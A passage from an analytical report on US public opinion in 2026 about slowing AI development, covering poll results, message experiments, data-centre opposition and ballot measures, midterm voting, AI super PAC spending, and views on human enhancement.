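One repeated poll question has results from after the breach. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March.

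The August and September figures both came after the breach, so the three-point rise between them doesn't measure its immediate effect. The rise could also be due to chance. If the August sample was the same size, the margin of error on the change would be almost 4 points, even before weighting. We can infer that no earlier figure was above 39%, but the published report doesn't give the pre-July figures needed to check for a jump.

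Polls about pace don't show a jump either. In February, at the end of May and in late September, three pollsters found that 63% to 65% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. The differences in their wording could hide a small change, but probably not a rise of 15 points.

ABC News did find a change in the answers to a question it had also asked before the breach. In April, Americans were about equally likely to trust Democrats and Republicans to handle AI, and in October they preferred Democrats by 26% to 19%. About half of respondents trusted neither party in both polls. However, this question is about parties rather than the pace of AI, and the October poll took place a few weeks before the midterm elections.

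The breach may have had little effect because many people already believed what it seemed to show. In June, a large majority of voters had told the AI Policy Institute that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it. News of uncontrolled agents would confirm these voters' opinion rather than change it. It might still make them feel more strongly, but a yes-or-no question would not measure that.

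A daily survey would be a much better test. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes an automated one, designed to collect comparable answers before, during and after incidents. The survey measures how much Americans support developing AI, not how fast they want it developed, but a sudden drop in support in late July would be good evidence that the breach mattered.

### Warnings from company leaders

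The heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about it. In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

That measures what people thought after the warnings, so it doesn't show whether the warnings changed their minds. Neither do the Politico and CBS News polls from that month, since pollsters began interviewing after Amodei published his essay. The best before-and-after figure is again the rise from 36% to 39% in perceived negative impact, which chance could explain. Even a clear rise would have had several possible causes, because an Anthropic researcher had also publicly resigned that month, and Senator Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence.

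Company leaders might be especially persuasive because they are warning about their own products, but they might also be easy to dismiss because most people don't trust their companies. Researchers could test this by attributing the same warning to a company head for some respondents and to an independent scientist for others. In its poll at the turn of June, YouGov asked about statements from AI leaders and Pope Leo XIV without naming the speakers. Few people agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, but nobody knows whether naming him would have raised or lowered that share.

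### What happens when people read about catastrophe

The strongest evidence comes from three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in total. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. They recruited participants through Prolific between February and June 2024. All were in the United States except 1,500 people from the United Kingdom in the second experiment.

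Participants in the treatment groups saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up by a point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

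That correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% test by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The capability result is more believable than most because it appeared in two separate experiments.

The experiments showed no consistent sign that the existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the third, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen. Fears in the ABC News poll followed the same order.

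However, people who rate AI as more dangerous may not want it slowed. Many AI researchers see a substantial chance of disaster and still don't prefer slower progress. Participants in earlier experiments in the series also answered questions about AI policy and were offered a petition for responsible AI development, but the main published results are risk ratings. Participants gave those ratings in the same session in which they read the headlines, so the effect might have faded within days.

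Reading longer texts can change people's broader opinions of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about severe risks from AI. Compared with their answers before reading, participants took a less positive view of AI's impact on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe.

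Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 147,324 for the change in views on society, meaning that the data were that many times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. This makes the change almost certain, but a Bayes factor doesn't measure its size.

The evidence on safety testing is weaker, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after they read the articles. If the later questions tended to get more doubtful answers, measured confidence would have fallen whatever participants read. Hou and colleagues also randomly assigned other participants to read neutral articles and answer the same questions, so comparing the groups would show how much of the fall came from the Doomsday packet.

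Views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, so people can become more negative about AI without becoming more worried about jobs. The evidence was inconclusive on fear of losing control of AI, which is closer to the argument for slowing down.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

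Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Estimates rose by 12 points on average among people who had heard a little about it, and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. If this pattern holds elsewhere, such talks might have a larger effect on the general public, most of whom know less about the arguments than Soares's audience did.

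But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and their average estimate beforehand was about three times that of AI researchers in 2023. There was no control group, and people may feel they ought to agree with a speaker they have just heard. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second, the rise is exaggerated. Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, and agreement rose only from 93% to 96% because it was already so high.

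### Distrust of AI companies

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses the 2023 AIMS supplement to estimate how strongly trust in AI companies is linked to support for slowing AI. It compares people who are alike in age, income, politics and other traits, and in their trust in governments and in AI itself. For each standard deviation of extra trust in AI companies, support for slowing AI was 0.27 standard deviations lower. On the survey's seven-point scales, that is about 0.4 points less support for about 1.8 points more trust.

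Perceived risk was more strongly linked to support for slowing AI, which was 0.49 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of perceived risk. Accounting for perceived risk halved the figure for company trust to 0.14. Distrust may make AI seem more dangerous, which may then make people want to slow it. But people who already think AI is dangerous also have good reason to distrust those building it, and a single survey can't show which came first.

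When asked directly, people who trusted governments more were less likely to support slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28). However, people who trust governments also tend to trust companies. Among people with similar trust in companies and in AI, those who trusted governments more were slightly more supportive of slowing down, perhaps because they expect a slowdown led by governments to work.

All of this is correlation, and the timing only partly fits distrust as a cause. Young adults lost trust in businesses' use of AI in the same year they became much more negative about AI. But among all adults, trust is still higher than in 2023, when a large majority already wanted AI slowed.

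### Why use and worry can rise together

People with more exposure to AI, including news about it, are less likely to want it slowed. In the 2023 AIMS data, the correlation between exposure and support for slowing down was −0.21. The link disappeared among people with similar levels of trust, so people with more exposure may be less cautious mainly because they trust AI and its makers more.

Worry about AI has grown along with its use. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who expected harm from it rose by 11 points. Gallup also found that people were becoming more knowledgeable about AI and more negative about it.

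Even if using AI reassures people, the effect on national opinion could be small. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of non-users and 45% of users are worried, and that using AI causes the whole gap. If the share of users grew from a third to half, the share of people who are worried would fall by only 2.5 percentage points (15 × 1/6), which bad news about jobs could easily outweigh.

People can also find AI useful and dislike its effect on everyone else. In the ABC News poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 57% said it was bad for society. In the CBS News poll, more workers thought AI would make their own job easier than thought it would make it harder, but they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. A student might use a chatbot because classmates do, yet wish nobody had one.

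Experience may also make AI seem more powerful. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI is worse than people at driving fell by seven percentage points, and the share who said the same about giving financial advice fell by six. People who have seen AI do part of their job well have a new reason to worry about losing that job.

People who say they know more about AI tend to have stronger feelings about it, both positive and negative. In a Quinnipiac poll, 44% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were excited about it and 50% were very concerned, compared with 12% and 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) also links concern to experience with chatbots, trust in science, and whether people favour precaution or unrestricted innovation.

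People who use AI also don't necessarily trust it. In both years, only about a fifth of Americans told Quinnipiac that they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. *The guarded engagement loop* suggests that rapid changes in AI can make users cautious and lead them to limit what they do with it. People may be using AI for more tasks while checking its answers as carefully as before.

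### Local data centres

Opposition to nearby data centres appears to have grown during 2026, from 49% in one poll to 72% in another. Excluding people who were neutral or gave no opinion removes most of that growth.

| Poll, 2026 | Oppose a local data centre | Support | Opposed among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 65% | 24% | 73% |
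| YouGov, May–June | 60% | 24% | 71% |
| ABC News, October | 72% | – | At least 72% |

Opposition was therefore already high in early 2026, and these polls don't show that data centres have turned more people against AI since then. Quinnipiac asked opponents about three possible reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of these reasons was about AI itself, so the answers can't show how many people oppose a data centre because they want AI slowed.

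Opposition to data centres is only somewhat higher where companies are more likely to build them, which suggests that living near a site is not the main thing that changes people's minds. ABC News found 78% opposed in rural areas and 69% in cities, where construction is much less likely. The effect of location could be somewhat larger than this nine-point gap, because rural areas have more Republicans, who are less opposed to data centres.

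The AI Policy Institute's June survey gives better evidence that some of this opposition to data centres is about AI. Fewer people wanted to ban a local data centre if it came with AI guardrails, even though the guardrails would not have reduced its noise or water use.

### Competition with China

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, which might make them oppose a slowdown. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 adults rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10. People more familiar with AI cared more about US leadership but were no more worried about China leading, so RAND thinks that worry comes from broader attitudes to China. In June 2026, only 22% told Pew Research Center (2026) that US leadership in AI was not too important or not at all important.

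Yet when pollsters ask people to choose between safety and leading in AI, the majority usually chooses safety. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the opposite. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority of voters would accept stricter rules even if China might take the lead. These polls don't show whether the China argument changes minds, because every respondent heard it.

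A randomised experiment in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, comes closer. All respondents read that an AI arms race between the U.S. and China was beginning. Some then read a short article with one of three messages: a security official urging investment to stay ahead of China, Elon Musk warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or Stephen Hawking giving the same warning and appealing to common humanity.

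The call to stay ahead of China had little effect. Musk's warning reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The report gives the reduction as 27% but doesn't explain what that is a percentage of. Hawking's article had little effect, even though it also warned of war. The two articles differed in both speaker and argument, so the experiment can't show whether the reduction was due to Musk himself.

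The result is evidence that warnings about a race can make people less willing to join it. But it's eight years old, and the questions were about military investment and cooperation with China. Someone might want less spending on AI weapons and still want American companies to develop other AI as fast as they can.

### Cues from party leaders

People often adopt the positions of politicians they like, and President Trump has given his supporters a clear one by calling warnings about AI a "hoax". In the ABC News poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Among MAGA Republicans, 53% supported building data centres, versus 30% of the public.

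These gaps are correlations, and people who already shared Trump's views may have been more likely to join his movement. Republicans also hear conflicting advice, because Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally, has called for federal action on AI.

The timing of the partisan divide gives some support to the idea that people take cues from their party. In the 2023 AIMS data, political ideology made no difference to support for slowing AI. Around the start of June 2026, YouGov found Democrats only five points more likely than Republicans to say AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, the gap in the AP-NORC poll was 22 points.

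Chance alone probably wouldn't produce a difference that large between the two 2026 polls if their samples were of typical size. But AP-NORC asked about AI in the United States, which may have prompted people to judge the president. An experiment could test this by telling a random half of Republican respondents about Trump's position before asking how fast AI should develop.

### What moves opinion on human enhancement

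None of the message experiments measured support for human enhancement, so they can't show whether fear of AI makes people want smarter humans. Most of the evidence on what would change opinion on enhancement comes from Pew's 2021 survey, in which brain implants were far more popular as a treatment for paralysis than as a way to think faster.

Safety and control also seem to help, since many respondents said they would find brain chips more acceptable if the chips could be turned off or implanted without surgery. But they were predicting their own reactions, and might still object to a chip with an off switch. Comparing randomly assigned groups who read different descriptions would give stronger evidence.

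Making genetic enhancement cheap and widely available might also win more support for it, since that would answer the complaint that only the rich would benefit. Wider access wouldn't answer the objection that enhancement meddles with nature, and it might increase the pressure on parents to use it.

A medical purpose is probably the most effective of these influences. However, some parents who support screening for disease might object if they learned that the same tools could be used to raise intelligence.

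## Do people vote and behave in line with their answers?

In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote, and almost every community that voted on limits to data centres approved them. But far more voters named the cost of living, and opponents of data centres mostly give reasons that have little to do with the pace of AI. Americans are also using AI more and more, although people can use it and still want companies to develop it more slowly.

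### How much did AI matter to voters?

In CNN's voter poll, 23% called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports the same 56% total from NBC's exit poll. The networks were probably reporting the same interviews, so the second figure isn't independent confirmation of the first.

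Many voters disliked AI but didn't base their vote on it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good. At least four in ten voters must therefore have expected harm without considering the issue crucial.

According to CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. So at most about 10% of voters named AI but not the cost of living. Since 56% named AI, at least about 36% (56 − 10 − 10) named all three.

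Rating questions like these let people call everything important. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. In a September poll, registered voters had put AI last of 13 issues. That is compatible with the 56%, because an issue can matter to someone and still matter less than 12 others, so the two results don't show that AI became more important to voters during the autumn.

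A better test is how people vote when their view of data centres conflicts with their party's. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. For most of them, the issue evidently did not outweigh party loyalty and other concerns.

Before the election, voters sounded more willing to act on the issue. Nearly three-quarters told Quinnipiac University they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But voters can say they favor such a candidate without having to give up their preferred party or their position on taxes.

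Opposition to data centres was associated with planning to vote Democratic. The Conversation (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 48% of opponents planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographic traits. It may not be causal, because anger about electricity bills could turn people against both data centres and the party in power.

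Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) reports that the share of people planning to vote Democratic rose from 54% to 61% between May and October among those living within about a mile of a data centre, and from 53% to 55% nationwide. But few respondents are likely to live that close. If each poll included 200 of them, the margin of error on the change would be about 10 points, so chance could explain the whole 7-point rise.

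Several Democrats who campaigned against data centres won. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives the example of Sherrod Brown, who called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won an Ohio Senate seat by 50% to 45.1%. But Democrats did well almost everywhere. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party typically loses midterm elections and that voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran.

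### What the ballot measures decided

Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). FOX 2 Detroit cites a consultancy's slightly higher count of 44 approved restrictions. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a tally by Ballotpedia, an election reference site, that covers ballots from the whole year and shows voters favouring limits in 46 of 47 decided measures.

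Part of the difference comes from what each source counts. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) counts communities, while the consultancy counts 21 restrictions in Ohio. Both figures are right if Wilmington's four referendums on separate pieces of land count individually.

The only exception in all these counts is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 residents. Voters there rejected a requirement for public hearings before large industrial projects, but they did not vote for a data centre itself.

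WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the unofficial results in the state with the most measures. County election boards had until 24 November to certify them.

| Type of measure in Ohio | Communities | Vote for the stricter side |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | Granville, Hubbard, Upper Sandusky | 76–82% |
| Ban on data centres above 7.5 or 25 megawatts | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon, Pataskala, Piqua, Sunbury, Trenton, Urbana | 61–80% |
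| Vote on a particular site, agreement or ordinance | Ashville, Monroeville, Wilmington | 79–87% |
| Conditions on tax incentives, and noise rules | Perry | 87% |
| Extra review or a citywide vote for large developments of any kind | Grove City, Monroe Township, Sprigg | 53–60% |

Certification is unlikely to change any of the outcomes, except perhaps in Sprigg and Grove City, where the results were closest. The measures that covered large developments of any kind had the least support, which suggests that voters objected to data centres in particular. But different towns voted on different measures, so local circumstances could also explain the difference in support.

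In recall elections, Piqua voters removed the mayor and two other city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta, and in Urbana 73% voted to remove the mayor. A recall is stronger evidence than a survey answer that voters care about an issue, because they are removing an official who also decides other town matters.

The communities that voted on data centres are not typical of the country. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, so people mostly got a vote where opponents had already organised. Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected data centres. In national polls between June and October, 57% to 72% of adults opposed having one nearby.

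The measures will probably do little to slow AI. Many apply only to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, some last only 180 days, and state law often protects already approved projects. Ohio has no statewide ban, although The Conversation mentions one. Campaigners there are still collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment.

Cleanview, a research firm, counted 1,062 planned data centres in the United States in June, according to Reuters (2026). If each of the 40 successful measures had stopped one of them, fewer than 4% would have been stopped, and companies could build many of the stopped ones somewhere else.

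### Why people oppose data centres

In the August survey, 65% of adults opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked people to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or its industry, and 10% utility costs.

The researchers' article doesn't specify whether these are shares of all respondents or only of opponents. The four figures add up to 66%, close to the 65% who opposed data centres, so they may be shares of all respondents. If so, about one in five opponents (13 ÷ 65) gave distrust of AI as the reason.

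Most opponents of the data centres gave reasons other than wanting slower AI. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, told reporters that she is not against AI or development in general. A vote against a data centre is therefore weak evidence that someone wants slower AI.

It still has some value, because people's own words reveal only what comes to mind first. In August, 10% mentioned utility costs, but in a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, 77% said they worried that AI would make electricity more expensive. Distrust of AI may also extend beyond the 13% who mentioned it. In the CBS News exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. The AI Policy Institute's finding that guardrails make a data centre more acceptable suggests the same thing.

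In the June poll of 4,531 people, 64% disagreed that building data centres rapidly was mainly a good thing, and 57% would oppose one in their own community. At least 7% therefore objected to rapid building but would not oppose a data centre nearby, so their objection was not only local. Slower building would probably slow AI, since companies train and run their models in data centres, but many respondents may have been thinking of the power grid.

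### Did campaign money test opinion on AI?

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, supports light federal rules, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress. The other, Public First, supports stricter oversight, and its donors include Anthropic and its head, Dario Amodei. It spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won.

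The 85% and 59% success rates are poor evidence of what voters want because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future contributed $8 million to defeating Bores and Public First spent $15 million to support him.

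Bores lost, even though the side that wanted stricter rules had spent more. According to HR NEWS (2026), he trailed 35% to 39.1% with most of the votes counted, and a group backed by Michael Bloomberg had spent another $10 million on the winner, who also had the retiring congressman's endorsement. Nobody can tell from the result how many people voted for or against Bores because of AI.

In other races, voters may not have known that AI was at issue. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for fighting Trump's MAGA movement and another that called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that an earlier advertisement for Gober did not mention AI directly. A vote for either man does not show how fast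 the voter wants AI to develop. McAdams called for federal guardrails even though Leading the Future supported him.

Both networks spent much less after the primaries. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculates from official spending records that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The observers he interviewed thought the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become.

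That explanation fits Leading the Future better than Public First, which was on the popular side but had spent only $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October. Leading the Future had another reason to concentrate on primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network considered money more effective there for making candidates known and influencing their AI policies.

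Darline Graham, the losing candidate in that title, was a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) treat such defeats as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. They also mention the strong national swing to the Democrats, which could have defeated Graham even if AI had not been an issue.

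### Using AI while wanting it slowed

People's everyday behaviour seems to contradict what they tell pollsters. The share of American adults who use chatbots has grown to about half, and half say AI is good for them personally. A sceptic could conclude that people who say they want slower AI don't mean it.

One person who gives up chatbots has almost no effect on the pace of AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 100 million users values a chatbot at $200 a year and slower AI development at $500 a year. Someone who quits alone loses $200 and, if each user has an equal effect on the pace, gains a hundred-millionth of $500. A law that slowed development would give each user the full $500 and let them keep the chatbots they already have, so it is reasonable for these people to use AI and vote for the law.

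Chatbot use is poor evidence of whether someone wants slower or faster AI, because people on both sides have reasons to use chatbots. Some users may want a slowdown only because they haven't considered what they would lose, such as a better model next year. Pollsters could test this by telling respondents what they would lose before asking for their opinion.

Actions that take time or risk a career are more informative. A website that tracks opposition to data centres, cited by Mother Jones, counts at least 268 local groups organising more than 300,000 people. That is about one American adult in 900, so very few opponents of data centres have joined a campaign, though few people campaign on any issue. At OpenAI, so many employees objected to Leading the Future's role in the Bores race that Brockman abandoned a planned $25 million donation. The employees were defending a supporter of regulation,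 which is not quite the same as asking OpenAI to slow down.

### Do people buy enhancement?

There is much less behaviour to examine for human enhancement. Virginia's voters approved protections for access to fertility treatment in November (Javaid, 2026, *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot measures*). Parents need IVF to screen embryos, but people can support access to IVF and still object to choosing embryos for intelligence.

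Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the parents who buy polygenic embryo screening, or of how many buy it to raise a child's intelligence rather than avoid disease. Total sales would understate interest, because most parents conceive without IVF and never face the decision. The most useful figure would be the share of IVF patients who pay for an intelligence score when a clinic offers one, because it would show how many of the people who say they would test embryos for low IQ actually do.

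For brain implants, even that comparison isn't possible yet. As far as is publicly known, surgeons implant them to treat conditions such as paralysis and Parkinson's disease, and healthy people can't buy one to think faster. So the lack of customers doesn't show that people would refuse them.

Even strong sales of either technology would not show that buyers want society to delay more powerful AI until people are smarter. Parents might pay for screening because they expect AI to advance quickly and want their child to be able to compete.
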